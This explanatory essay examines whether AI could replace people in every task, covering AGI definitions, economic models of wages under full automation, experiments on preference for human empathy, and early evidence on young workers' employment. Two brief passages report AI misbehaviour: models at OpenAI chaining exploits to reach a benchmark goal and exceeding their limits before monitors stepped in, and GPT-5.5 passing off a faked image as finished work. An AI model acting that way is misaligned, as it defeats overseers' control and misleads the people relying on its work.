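# AI That Can Replace People in Every Task: Risks to Human Work, Relationships and Agency

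## What would it mean for AI to replace people in every task?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that could do all or nearly all the work people do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and several of its competitors are trying to build it. Machines have taken over parts of human work since the Industrial Revolution, but there has always been much they could not do. A conventional computer follows rules written by a programmer, so it can handle payroll but is of little use in caring for a cancer patient or drafting a legal brief. Modern AI learns from examples, and the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that this allows it to be used in work that depends on judgement. They also cite a 2024 survey in which 52% of American workers said they worried about what AI would do to their jobs.

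Jobs get most of the attention, but personal relationships and agency are at risk too. Agency here means the ability to form one's own aims and act on them, alone or with others. A person can lose any one of these without losing the others. A translator can lose her job but keep her friends. A teenager with no job to lose can gradually start spending his evenings with a chatbot instead of his classmates. A manager can keep her job and salary but lose some agency by approving an AI system's recommendations without reading them.

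OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), writes in *Our principles* that AI will give people "more capability and agency", though he adds that a good outcome is not guaranteed. Capability and agency are different, however. Someone with a tireless assistant can get more done, but she may no longer choose what gets done, and other people may no longer need her agreement.

### Tasks, roles and two ways to use a machine

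A task is a single piece of work, such as drafting a letter or lifting a patient. A role is a position that someone holds among other people, such as nurse, judge, friend or parent. It consists of tasks and of what others expect from the person who holds it. Engineers mostly measure AI on tasks, but people mainly stand to lose roles, so much of the risk depends on how many of a role's tasks a machine can take over before the role disappears.

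How people use AI also matters. AI is a substitute for someone's work if it can do the work in their place, so cheaper AI lowers demand for that work. It is a complement if it makes the person's contribution more valuable, so cheaper AI raises demand. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance. The "Automator" uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained worker through an inspection, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do it. The "Assistant" takes diagnostic data and photographs from a trained mechanic, recommends tests and fills in the paperwork, but is useful only to someone with experience.

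An airline might buy either tool to keep its planes flying at low cost. The Automator would undercut the 161,000 Americans in the trade, whose median pay is $79,000, by making their training unnecessary, while the Assistant would make that training more valuable. The Automator would make untrained workers more useful, at least until robots can do the manual work.

Acemoglu and colleagues think that AI will more often be better at assisting people than at replacing them. They argue that a tool that replaces an expert has to be right nearly all the time, whereas a stethoscope helps a doctor despite being far from infallible. This argument depends on AI being unreliable, so it weakens as AI makes fewer mistakes. Companies also may not build the tools that serve workers best, because of what the economist Erik Brynjolfsson calls the Turing Trap, the pull towards machines that imitate people instead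 of extending what they can do.

### Two definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Restrepo (2025), instead defines it by the computing power a machine would need to do a person's work. Under this definition, AGI has arrived once, for every kind of valuable work, a machine could do what a person does in a given stretch of time with a finite amount of computing power.

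AI could meet either definition without meeting the other. If AI outdid people at 60% of all work by value but could not do the rest, it would satisfy OpenAI's wording, and people would still have the other 40% to themselves. It would not satisfy Restrepo's definition, which covers all work. However, Restrepo's definition does not require AI to be cheap, or better than people at anything. If it took an entire data centre to replicate one plumber, α would still be finite, but plumbers would have little to fear. Restrepo acknowledges that his AGI makes it feasible to do all work with compute, but not necessarily practical.

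Restrepo has to make two further assumptions to extend his argument to all work. The first is that computers can control machines well enough to do physical jobs, with the energy counted as part of the cost. The second, more contentious assumption is that AI can do work that seems to need a human being, such as therapy. Restrepo treats the missing human touch as a deficit that more computing power can make up. He imagines a system that matches the best therapists in the world, knows its patient perfectly and never tires, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. Some people surely would, and it is not obvious that more computing power could ever change their minds. But his claim requires only that enough people would accept the AI.

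Full substitution means that AI, with robots where needed, can do every task that people do. This is much closer to Restrepo's definition than to OpenAI's, but it is broader than both because neither covers the many unpaid things that friends and parents do.

### Why the last task matters

The gap between "most" and "all" may look like a technicality. It isn't, and some arithmetic about a bookkeeper is enough to show why.

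Suppose a bookkeeper works 40 hours a week for 20 clients, two hours each. If AI takes over 30 of those hours, each client needs only half an hour of her time, so she can serve 80 clients. A town with 2,000 clients would then need 25 bookkeepers instead of 100, unless cheaper bookkeeping attracted new clients. If the number of clients rose to 8,000, all 100 bookkeepers would keep their jobs, and if it rose further, the town would need more bookkeepers than before.

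If AI does a share s of the hours, demand has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − s) for employment to hold. If AI does 30 of a bookkeeper's 40 hours, the factor is 4. At 36 hours it is 10, and at 39 it is 40. Whether demand grows that much depends on how customers respond to price. If fees fall in step with the bookkeeper's hours and the software costs next to nothing, employment holds exactly when total spending on bookkeeping stays the same. Customers will spend more on some services, but demand for bookkeeping presumably has a limit, because a small firm has only so many accounts to keep.

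At 40 hours the formula fails because it divides by zero. Each earlier improvement in the AI made the bookkeeper's remaining hours more productive, but the last one makes them unnecessary. Growth in demand doesn't bring her job back as long as the software costs less than she does, because the software also serves every new client.

The same holds for the economy as a whole. A bookkeeper whose occupation disappears can normally look for another in which people still do something that machines cannot. Under full substitution, AI can also do whatever she retrains for. She might still find paid work, since people in Restrepo's model continue to earn a wage, capped by what it would cost to do their work with compute. But she would have to compete with AI on price in every occupation.

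### From ability to displacement

AI that can do a person's work will replace them only if it also costs less than they do, the law allows it, and the people who receive the work accept the change.

Cost can keep people in work that robots are able to do, as house cleaning shows. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that in San Francisco, the startup Tau Robotics will send a humanoid robot to clean a home for $60 an hour. A rival, Asimov, sends a human cleaner covered in sensors, at prices that start at $10 an hour after a free first visit. Neither is an ordinary market price, because both firms mainly want data for training robots, but a customer who only wants a clean kitchen has no reason to hire the robot.

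The law matters most in work where mistakes can kill people. American aircraft mechanics must either pass federal exams or work under a certified colleague, so an airline that bought the Automator could not simply dismiss its certified staff. In medicine, *AI #175*, a 2026 issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, includes the announcement of a platform cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. Its AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through many steps without instructions for each one, adjust medications and order laboratory tests under a physician's oversight. The rules therefore keep a doctor in place, but they do not specify how many patients one doctor may oversee.

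Acceptance is the loosest condition. Patients may refuse an AI therapist that is as good as a human one. Customers also put up with automated phone menus that are plainly worse than a person answering the phone, because companies don't offer them a receptionist. "Able to do the task" therefore means able to do it well enough for whoever decides whether to use the AI, who is often not the person receiving the service.

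Engineering has been making AI more capable and cheaper. But people decide what the law allows and what they will accept, so they could in principle prevent a machine from replacing them even if it were better than any human.

### What AI can do at the end of 2026

AI is quickly getting better at work done on a computer. The Remote Labor Index (Ren, Hausenloy et al., 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as a floor plan or an animated advertisement, and measures how often human judges find the result at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By mid-2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), which rightly warns against reading the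 score as a share of jobs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the same model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices. But it still falls short on most of the freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety found that projects which take people longer were no harder for AI, and that the mid-2026 models still couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, calls the new model "almost" AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, but he means for intellectual tasks on a computer, and he notes that this leaves out most actual jobs.

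Progress on physical work lags well behind. The best robot hands now match human dexterity, though not human sensitivity of touch. The hard part is repeating a task hundreds of times a day for years in a dusty or greasy place. The Hindustan Times article reports that more than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese wheel-bearing factory where humanoid robots load parts with a success rate above 98% but take 35 to 40 seconds per cycle, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker.

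### Is full substitution a category error?

Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that talk of AI replacing human intelligence is a category error, and would remain one however much AI improved. If this objection is right, all these measurements are irrelevant.

Fenoglio draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to take on a commitment. Others can challenge it, ask for reasons and hold the speaker to the consequences, and a community keeps track of who is committed to what. A language model produces sentences without taking part in any of this. People decide whether its output is correct and answer for acting on it, and output that nobody takes up has no standing. Fenoglio insists that these are facts about the model's position among people, so a more capable model would not change them.

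A program could do a judge's tasks, for example, without filling her role. It might write a ruling that no lawyer could tell from hers, but her ruling binds the parties because she holds an office and answers for what she does in it.

Fenoglio seems right that responsibility currently rests with people, and he leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems a standing of their own. But a machine can displace people without taking over their role in his sense. It is enough that whoever pays for the work settles for what the machine produces. Fenoglio observes that cars took over many of the functions of horses without reproducing animal physiology, and he takes this to show that doing the same job does not make two things the same in kind. That is true, but his example also shows that horses could lose their work to something different in kind.

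One person can also take responsibility for a lot of work that AI does. Suppose the law requires a person to answer for every set of accounts, and this takes one of the bookkeeper's 40 hours. If AI does the rest, the town needs only one fortieth as many bookkeepers at current demand, and demand would have to grow fortyfold to keep them all employed.

Checking AI's work currently takes time and skill. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on its freelance projects, the judge passed 17.9% of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, and an evaluator had to open the 3D model to find out. A defender of Fenoglio's argument could reply that answering for work means doing this checking. But AI's poor checking is a lack of ability that better models may well overcome, and Fenoglio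 meant his argument to hold at every level of ability.

Personal relationships could also suffer, even if the objection is right. People who use a chatbot may stop calling their friends, although the chatbot perhaps cannot be a friend itself, since nobody can hold it to a promise.

Fenoglio's account, if anything, gives more reason to worry about agency. He discusses a July 2026 incident in which AI models under evaluation at OpenAI chained together unforeseen exploits to reach a benchmark goal and exceeded their intended limits before human monitors stepped in. He concludes that fast systems can act too quickly for people to control, while people remain accountable. A supervisor in that position keeps her job but has to answer for decisions she had no time to make.

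## What work and wages would be left for people?

In the past, when machines took over work, new work eventually appeared for people. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) presents an influential economic model of this process. In the model, production consists of tasks, and firms assign each task to people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, while the invention of new tasks, in which people start with an advantage, creates work for people.

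In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo examine how automation and new tasks affect the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work. Automation always lowers the labour share, but it can still increase total demand for labour by raising productivity. New tasks always raise both. The spreadsheet, for instance, automated bookkeepers' arithmetic, made accounts cheaper and created the new job of building financial models. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that over the three decades before 2019, machines displaced American workers faster than before, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks brought back fewer of them.

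New tasks would still appear under full substitution, but people would have no head start in them. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) explains why by breaking jobs into pieces much smaller than those in a job description, such as recalling a theory or reading a student's expression. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI, looked like a new occupation, but it consists of defining a goal, drafting, reading the result and judging it, all of which people had long done. An AI that can do every small piece and combine them can do a new job as soon as someone invents it. The ability to combine them is an extra assumption, since a system could manage every step of a project and still fail at the whole, but full substitution includes that ability.

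### An economy in which compute can do everything

To work out what would happen to wages in that case, Restrepo assumes that AGI arrives in his sense and that the economy's stock of compute keeps growing without limit. AGI in his sense means that α, the compute needed to match a given amount of human effort, becomes finite for every kind of work.

He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand, or become ever more expensive, for the economy to keep growing. He suggests that it includes producing energy, feeding people, logistics, science and national security. Supplementary work can stay fixed in quantity, without its price soaring, while everything else grows. He suggests that it includes arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, the courts and academic economics.

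Restrepo's main result is that compute eventually does all the bottleneck work. For example, if only people could repair the power grid, repairs would limit growth and their price would rise, because the number of repairers is roughly fixed while the rest of the economy grows with compute. But machines can do the repairs with a finite amount of compute, so at some price it becomes worthwhile to divert compute to the grid, however inefficient the machines are. People can still do repairs, but the supply no longer depends on how many repairers there are.

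Comparative advantage is the usual reason for expecting people to keep some of this work. Susskind's *What Will Remain for People to Do* illustrates it by imagining that the footballer Lionel Messi is also the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still leave the knitting to others, because he earns far more by spending his time on football. In the same way, AI could be better than people at everything and still leave them the tasks in which its lead is smallest.

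Messi's hours are limited, but compute keeps growing. In his slides *We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo uses the example of bread and wine. If AI baked the bread and people made the wine, there would be more bread every year but no more wine, so at some point it would be better to put some of the compute into wine. This is consistent with David Ricardo's nineteenth-century theory of comparative advantage. In his example of two countries and two goods, at least one country specialises, but a country with enough resources can make both goods and set their relative price.

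Susskind accepts that comparative advantage guarantees people some work, but not necessarily enough pay to live on. In his earlier models, workers crowd into a shrinking set of tasks until their wages fall to zero.

Restrepo's wages do not fall to zero. If all work is bottleneck work, total output in the long run is

Y = A(Q + Σ CEU(s)H(s))

Here Y is output, Q is the stock of compute, and A is the extra output from one more unit of compute. H(s) is the number of people with skill s. CEU(s), short for compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to replace one of them at whichever of their tasks needs the most compute. The Σ adds up the people of every skill, measured in compute.

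A worker whose task would otherwise take 50 units of compute frees those units to produce 50 × A elsewhere, where A is the output of one unit. Competition drives her wage to that amount, because an employer who had to pay more would use the compute instead. Before AGI, machines and people can multiply each other's output, so a growing stock of machines makes each worker more valuable. The formula only adds their contributions together, so more machines no longer have that effect.

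Take 100 workers who are each worth 50 units of compute, and let one unit of compute produce $1 of output.

| Compute (Q) | Total output (Y) | Each worker's wage | All wages together | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $10,000 | $50 | $5,000 | 50% |
| 45,000 | $50,000 | $50 | $5,000 | 10% |
| 495,000 | $500,000 | $50 | $5,000 | 1% |

Between the first row and the last, the economy grows fiftyfold while workers' wages stay the same. All of the growth goes to the owners of the compute.

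The real economy is still far from resembling the bottom row. Restrepo uses a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second, and puts the capacity of one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If AI needed as much compute as a brain does, the 2023 stock would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million to match 8 billion people. AI may need far less for many kinds of work. Restrepo also cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, which would make the human contribution negligible under any of these assumptions.

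Better software does not necessarily lower wages in this model. If the compute needed for every kind of work halved, each worker would be worth half as much compute, but that compute would be twice as productive, so the wage would stay at $50. If the compute needed halved only for bookkeeping, bookkeepers' pay would fall by nearly half.

Some supplementary work may never be automated, and Restrepo thinks this could include much of what people do today. But wages for this work would not keep rising. If a potter's pay rose above the cost of the compute needed to replace him, it would be cheaper to automate his work.

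Wages do grow in an extended version of the model in which AI also does science, because new knowledge makes both people and compute more productive. If compute grows by 10% a year and this yields 5% technical progress, output grows by 15% and wages by 5%. Workers would get richer, but their share of income would still shrink towards zero.

### Better off than when?

Restrepo also proves that the average wage with AGI is at least as high as it was before. Suppose it was $40 before AGI and then fell to $30. Ten workers with a typical mix of skills could withdraw to a "no-AGI zone", work as people used to and produce $400. The rest of the economy would lose only the $300 they had been adding, so total output would rise. But a competitive market already arranges production so that no such move can raise output. The average wage therefore cannot have fallen to $30.

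This proof starts from a world with no compute. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, their published response to Restrepo, point out that the real transition starts from today's partial automation, and they doubt that workers would gain from there. Machines already make many workers more productive, and a zone without computers could not match those workers' current pay. In Restrepo's own account, total wages can drop suddenly during the transition if compute is plentiful and firms automate each kind of work as soon as someone finds the algorithm.

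Korinek and Suh's model gives an idea of how large the loss could be. In the model, people can do every task, but machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity, which rises as computing advances. The tasks are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the others. For a given stock of capital, automation first raises wages because machines make everything else cheaper to produce. It later lowers them because there are fewer tasks that only people can do.

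In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage under full automation is the same as the wage with no automation at all, so Restrepo's guarantee only just holds. They choose starting values that give workers 66% of income, roughly as in a modern economy. Their formulas then give a wage of about 1.4 at the start and 0.5 under full automation, so pay would fall by nearly two thirds even though the guarantee holds.

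The collapse also comes before machines can do everything. The bookkeeper's job held up until machines could do the last hour of her work, because she could serve ever more clients until then, but across the whole economy displaced workers from every occupation compete for the tasks that remain. Labour stops being scarce once the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this happens at 10/11, or about 91%, while 9% of tasks are still beyond any machine. In Korinek and Suh's illustration of that case, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%.

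More capital can make labour scarce again, so wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to saving. Korinek and Suh simulate several scenarios. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and the tasks never run out, output and wages both grow by about 2% a year, much as they have in rich countries over the past century. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before the 20 years are up, while output growth eventually reaches 18% a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of work that machines cannot do, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse there too, but they start to recover around the ninth year, when enough capital has built up.

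Always having some work that only people can do would not protect wages if automation went too fast. With the parameter values Korinek and Suh chose for their model, wages grow fastest in the long run if machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18% a year, capital cannot grow fast enough to keep up, and wages collapse. These percentages depend heavily on the parameter values, and nobody has measured what share of the remaining tasks machines take over each year in the real economy.

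In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht argues that demand for human labour would collapse only if none of people's spending, whatever they bought, went towards human labour any more. This is a good argument against the view that no work would be left, but it is little guide to what that work would pay. In Korinek and Suh's model, everyone still works after wages collapse, some of them at tasks that machines could do just as well.

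Averages also leave out large differences between workers. When Korinek and Suh let skill vary, a shrinking group at the top earns more and more while everyone else's pay falls to the level set by machines. The workers with the most training lose the most when AI matches their skills. Restrepo finds that the speed of the change depends on what limits AI. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move between tasks. If the limit is algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some people's pay, while people whose work AI still can't do earn a large temporary premium.

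Thompson and colleagues think compute may well remain scarce. By their figures, microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Better algorithms can make up for slow progress in hardware, and between 2014 and 2023 they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. More efficient hardware contributed a factor of only 45, and higher spending on compute contributed the most. Thompson and colleagues think efficiency gains are easier to sustain than ever higher spending. They expect a mixture of the two kinds of transition, with some tasks automated only once algorithms improve and others only once more compute is available.

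All these results also assume that workers receive what they add to output. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to change that.

### Land, energy and minerals

Farmers in the no-AGI zone would need land and its workshops would need power, and they would have to bid against data centres for both. Suppose ten farmers together grow food worth $1,000 and pay $600 in rent, which leaves each with $40. If the AI economy raises the rent to $900, each farmer keeps $10 from the same harvest.

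Restrepo concedes that his proof fails if the economy depends on other scarce resources. He expects the damage to be limited, since AI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues that the sum of wages and rents would still rise, and that people own the land just as they own their labour. But they don't own it equally, and higher rents would not compensate a tenant farmer for lower wages.

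Korinek and Suh are more pessimistic. They rerun their gentlest scenario, in which machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, with a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that earns 10% of all income. Wages, which rose for ever in the original scenario, now peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce. The fixed resource limits how much capital is worth building while automation continues, so automation outpaces the growth of capital however many hard tasks remain.

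When Korinek and Suh let AI automate research and so speed up technical progress in their model, wages instead recover from the collapse and then grow faster and faster. They expect scarce resources to limit research eventually, but they do not model both effects together. Whether wages rise in the long run therefore depends on whether new knowledge increases what can be produced from land, energy and minerals faster than the AI economy uses them up, and none of these models shows whether it will.

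### Would customers insist on a person?

The argument so far assumes that buyers don't care who does the work. Restrepo treats the lack of a human touch as something that only raises α, the compute needed to satisfy the customer. He asks whether parents would refuse a far better diagnosis for their sick child because a machine made it.

That argument is persuasive for a diagnosis, where parents want the child to get well. It is less persuasive for a footrace, because spectators want to see what a human body can do, and no amount of compute can turn a robot into a human. Thompson and colleagues make this objection about athletes. In the model, α would be infinite for such work.

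Restrepo replies in his slides that art and sport compete with entertainment made by AI, and that their value depends on culture. For example, he says the American football star Tom Brady would be poor if he were Colombian. Even if everyone valued some human art without limit, he argues, it would support growing wages only "for a select few". This is plausible for performances that millions can watch on a screen, but less so for nursing or teaching, where one person can attend to only a few others at a time.

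Wages would depend heavily on how people's spending changes as they get richer. In the bottom row of the table above, income is $500,000 and each of the 100 workers earns $50. Suppose instead that people always spent a tenth of their income on services that only a human could provide. They would spend $50,000, enough to pay each worker $500, and that amount would grow with the economy. If they spent a fixed sum however rich they became, wages would not grow. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects demand for these services to grow and workers to move into a "relational sector", where the person who provides a service is part of its value, much as earlier generations left farms for factories and offices.

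The economist Adam Ozimek collects evidence of demand for human work in *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, an essay for the think tank Economic Innovation Group. The United States has more than 200,000 working musicians and composers, more than at any time since 1850, even though the player piano dates from 1895 and recorded music is now almost free. Restaurants have had tablets for ordering and paying since 2013, but 1.9 million Americans still wait tables. Ozimek also suggests that people buy more human service as they grow richer, since expensive restaurants employ more staff per guest and rarely hand out tablets.

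Ozimek's examples are weaker than they look. A reader of his essay commented that the American population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900 but the number of musicians only two and a half times, so there are about half as many musicians per head. Tablets can take orders but can't carry plates, so they don't show how many waiters would keep their jobs if a cheap robot could carry them too. Ozimek also grants that recorded sound put cinema musicians out of work and that factories make nearly all furniture.

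Chess is a clearer case, because machines play it better than any person. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, hoped that a human and a computer together would keep beating a computer alone. Susskind observes that they did not, and that human chess became more popular anyway. People enjoy seeing others push against human limits. But most people who play chess aren't paid for it, so its popularity is better evidence of what people like to do and watch than of how many could earn a living that way.

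### Quality and the person

A patient may choose a human doctor because they expect better advice or because they want advice from a human being. Better AI removes only the first reason. An experimenter has to vary who wrote the advice separately from who the reader thinks wrote it to tell the two reasons apart.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, had 1,454 participants each read a medical question from an online forum and one answer, by either a doctor or ChatGPT, and rate the answer's empathy from 1 to 5. The researchers told some participants who had really written the answer and misled the others. ChatGPT's answers scored 3.65 when readers thought a doctor had written them and 3.30 when they knew an AI had. Doctors' answers scored 2.58 when readers knew a doctor had written them and 2.33 when they thought a chatbot had.

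Whether a person wrote the answer therefore did matter to readers, by about 0.3 points. The text mattered roughly three times as much, and readers rated the chatbot's answers above the doctors' even when they knew who had written each one. The comparison favors AI, though, because the doctors were answering strangers on a public forum, and independent coders found their replies much more hurried. A doctor with more time might have closed much of the gap.

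Other experiments keep the work the same and change only whether it is attributed to a human or an AI. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with more than 6,000 people, who judged identical messages more empathic, supportive and authentic when they believed a human had sent them. The difference came mainly from messages that expressed shared feeling and care. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a similar result in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty and meaning when they were labeled as made by AI.

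In *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), readers rated poems lower after learning that AI had helped write them, and most of the drop came from poems in the first person. This suggests that a first-person poem loses something if nobody had the experience it seems to report. Susskind similarly distinguishes understanding what someone feels from feeling it with them. He thinks AI already understands feelings well, often better than people do, but cannot share them unless it is in some sense conscious.

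People may rate one option higher and still choose another for themselves. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants repeatedly chose between a sympathetic message from a person and one from an AI, with the source truthfully labelled. In the first three studies, they chose the person 57%, 58% and 62% of the time, yet rated the AI's messages higher. The AI's lead was nearly a full point on a seven-point scale when students had written the human messages, but only about 0.2 points when the human messages were a selection of especially good ones, some of them by trained crisis responders.

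A split of roughly 60 to 40 is a mild preference, and the participants didn't have to pay for their choice. In practice, a human therapist charges by the hour, while a chatbot is available at any time for almost nothing. Wages in such work would depend on how much more people would pay for a human, which none of these experiments measured. The experiments also used short written messages, often about imagined misfortunes, and the preference for human company at a deathbed could be much stronger.

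Some people think that humans ought to do certain work, whatever customers prefer. Korinek and Suh call the jobs of priests, judges and lawmakers "nostalgic" if society reserves them for humans after machines could do them equally well. Enough such jobs would keep labour scarce and wages growing. Susskind doubts that people would hold to this view in most cases. Someone who wants a human judge partly because human judges decide better will change her mind once they no longer do. Only someone who gives no weight to results can be sure of never changing her mind.

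Limiting automation to protect wages would also sacrifice more output over time. Korinek and Suh consider a government that limits automation to make wages grow as fast as possible, in a world where machines could do everything within 20 years. The government would not need to intervene until about year 14. After that, wages would keep growing instead of collapsing, but the economy would give up a growing share of its potential output, eventually almost all of it.

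Tastes may change too. According to a New York Times column republished by Zawya in 2026, no player piano ever imitated a person, whereas AI does little else, and people who spend their days with simulated company may come to prefer it. In the poetry experiment, readers who knew AI tools well marked the first-person poems down less, which is a slight hint of such a change. But knowing that AI is in use can also make people more suspicious. Rubin and colleagues found that readers who suspected, without being prompted, that AI had helped with a message from a human rated it as less empathic and supportive. Someone who sells sympathy or stories in writing can therefore lose the premium for being human because customers cannot check. A nurse at the bedside does not have this problem, at least until robots can pass for people.

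## Has AI begun to displace people from work?

American employment has held up so far. In October 2026 employers added 165,000 jobs and unemployment fell to 4.1%, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures reported by the New York Times and quoted in PJ Media's *AI Spending and Hiring Are Driving the Economy* (2026). The bureau also raised its counts for August and September by a combined 84,000 jobs.

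National employment totals can hide a lot of displacement, because an electrician hired to wire a data centre offsets a copywriter whose clients have switched to a chatbot. AI spending may be creating many jobs like the electrician's at the moment. Skanda Amarnath, head of Employ America, estimates that the kinds of spending most closely tied to AI contribute well over 7.5% of American GDP.

EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a 14 October analysis by Yale's Budget Lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. The mix of occupations had not clearly shifted with the arrival of AI either. But a comparison across the whole workforce can easily miss a change that affects only people in their early twenties.

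### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of such a change comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. The study follows a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. Its results first appeared in August 2025 and were revised a year later.

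They measure an occupation's exposure to AI mainly with ratings, made with the help of GPT-4, of how susceptible its tasks are to automation by a language model, and sort occupations into five groups by these ratings. They also use Anthropic's data on requests to its model Claude, which distinguish requests that hand a task over to the AI from requests for help with it.

The sample shows no widespread displacement. Employment grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

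Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations now have 89 young workers for every 100 they had at the start, and the others have 110, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that employment of young people in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others. The shortfall has grown from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

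The 19% therefore partly reflects growth elsewhere. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because they dismissed a fifth of those already there. Young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and the decline was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Reduced hiring spares people who already have a job, but it could cause problems later. The former Federal Reserve economist Claudia Sahm has asked where senior staff would come from if junior roles disappeared.

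The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI as a substitute. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the share of each occupation's Claude use in which people handed over tasks. With other kinds of use held constant, employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where this share was one standard deviation higher. The effect was smaller for older workers. Where people mostly used Claude as a complement, employment was flat or rising, and workers over 40 did slightly better than those in other occupations. More recent data on Claude use show the same pattern for substitution, but the pattern for complementary use is less clear among young workers.

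One possible reason for the difference between age groups is that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, which is most of what new graduates have to offer. Experienced workers also know things that nobody has written down. After the researchers adjusted for education, employment of older workers still grew faster in occupations that depend on experience, but the slower growth for young workers in textbook-heavy occupations was no longer statistically significant.

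Base pay has hardly changed in response to AI. Starting pay for young recruits shows no obvious relationship with exposure to AI, so the fall in wages that some models of full automation predict has not begun here. Employers may be reluctant to cut wages and prefer to hire fewer people. The data also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the highly paid occupations that AI affects most.

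### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused. They tested several other explanations, and the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so the end of the tech industry's hiring boom does not fully explain it. The gap also remains when they account for remote work and for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, which began to rise a few months before ChatGPT appeared.

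Some of the decline came before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, compared with 2018 and 2019. By November 2022 it had fallen back to roughly where it started. A return to normal would have stopped there, but the decline continued for about another 17 points. This makes the pandemic boom an unlikely explanation for the recent decline, but it doesn't rule out other lasting changes, such as the harm that school closures did to young people's education.

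Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. The gap in young people's employment growth between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI is about 18 points. It shrinks to about 9 when the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates. The smaller figure is better if graduates' employment has suffered for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI replaces the knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Occupations that employ few graduates show a similar gap, which suggests that graduates' other problems don't explain the whole gap.

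The ADP sample may also exaggerate the gap, because it contains too many large firms and people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. The results are similar for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ mostly for education, health and public administration, where the government survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed occupations. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain part of the difference. The gap therefore looks real in office industries, but 19% is probably too high for the economy as a whole.

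Brynjolfsson and colleagues add in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revision, that one of their tests has become less reliable. The test compares more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, to rule out that young people just happened to work for firms in trouble. The results still point in the same direction, but their size now depends heavily on how the researchers set up the test.

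### Fewer jobs without more unemployment

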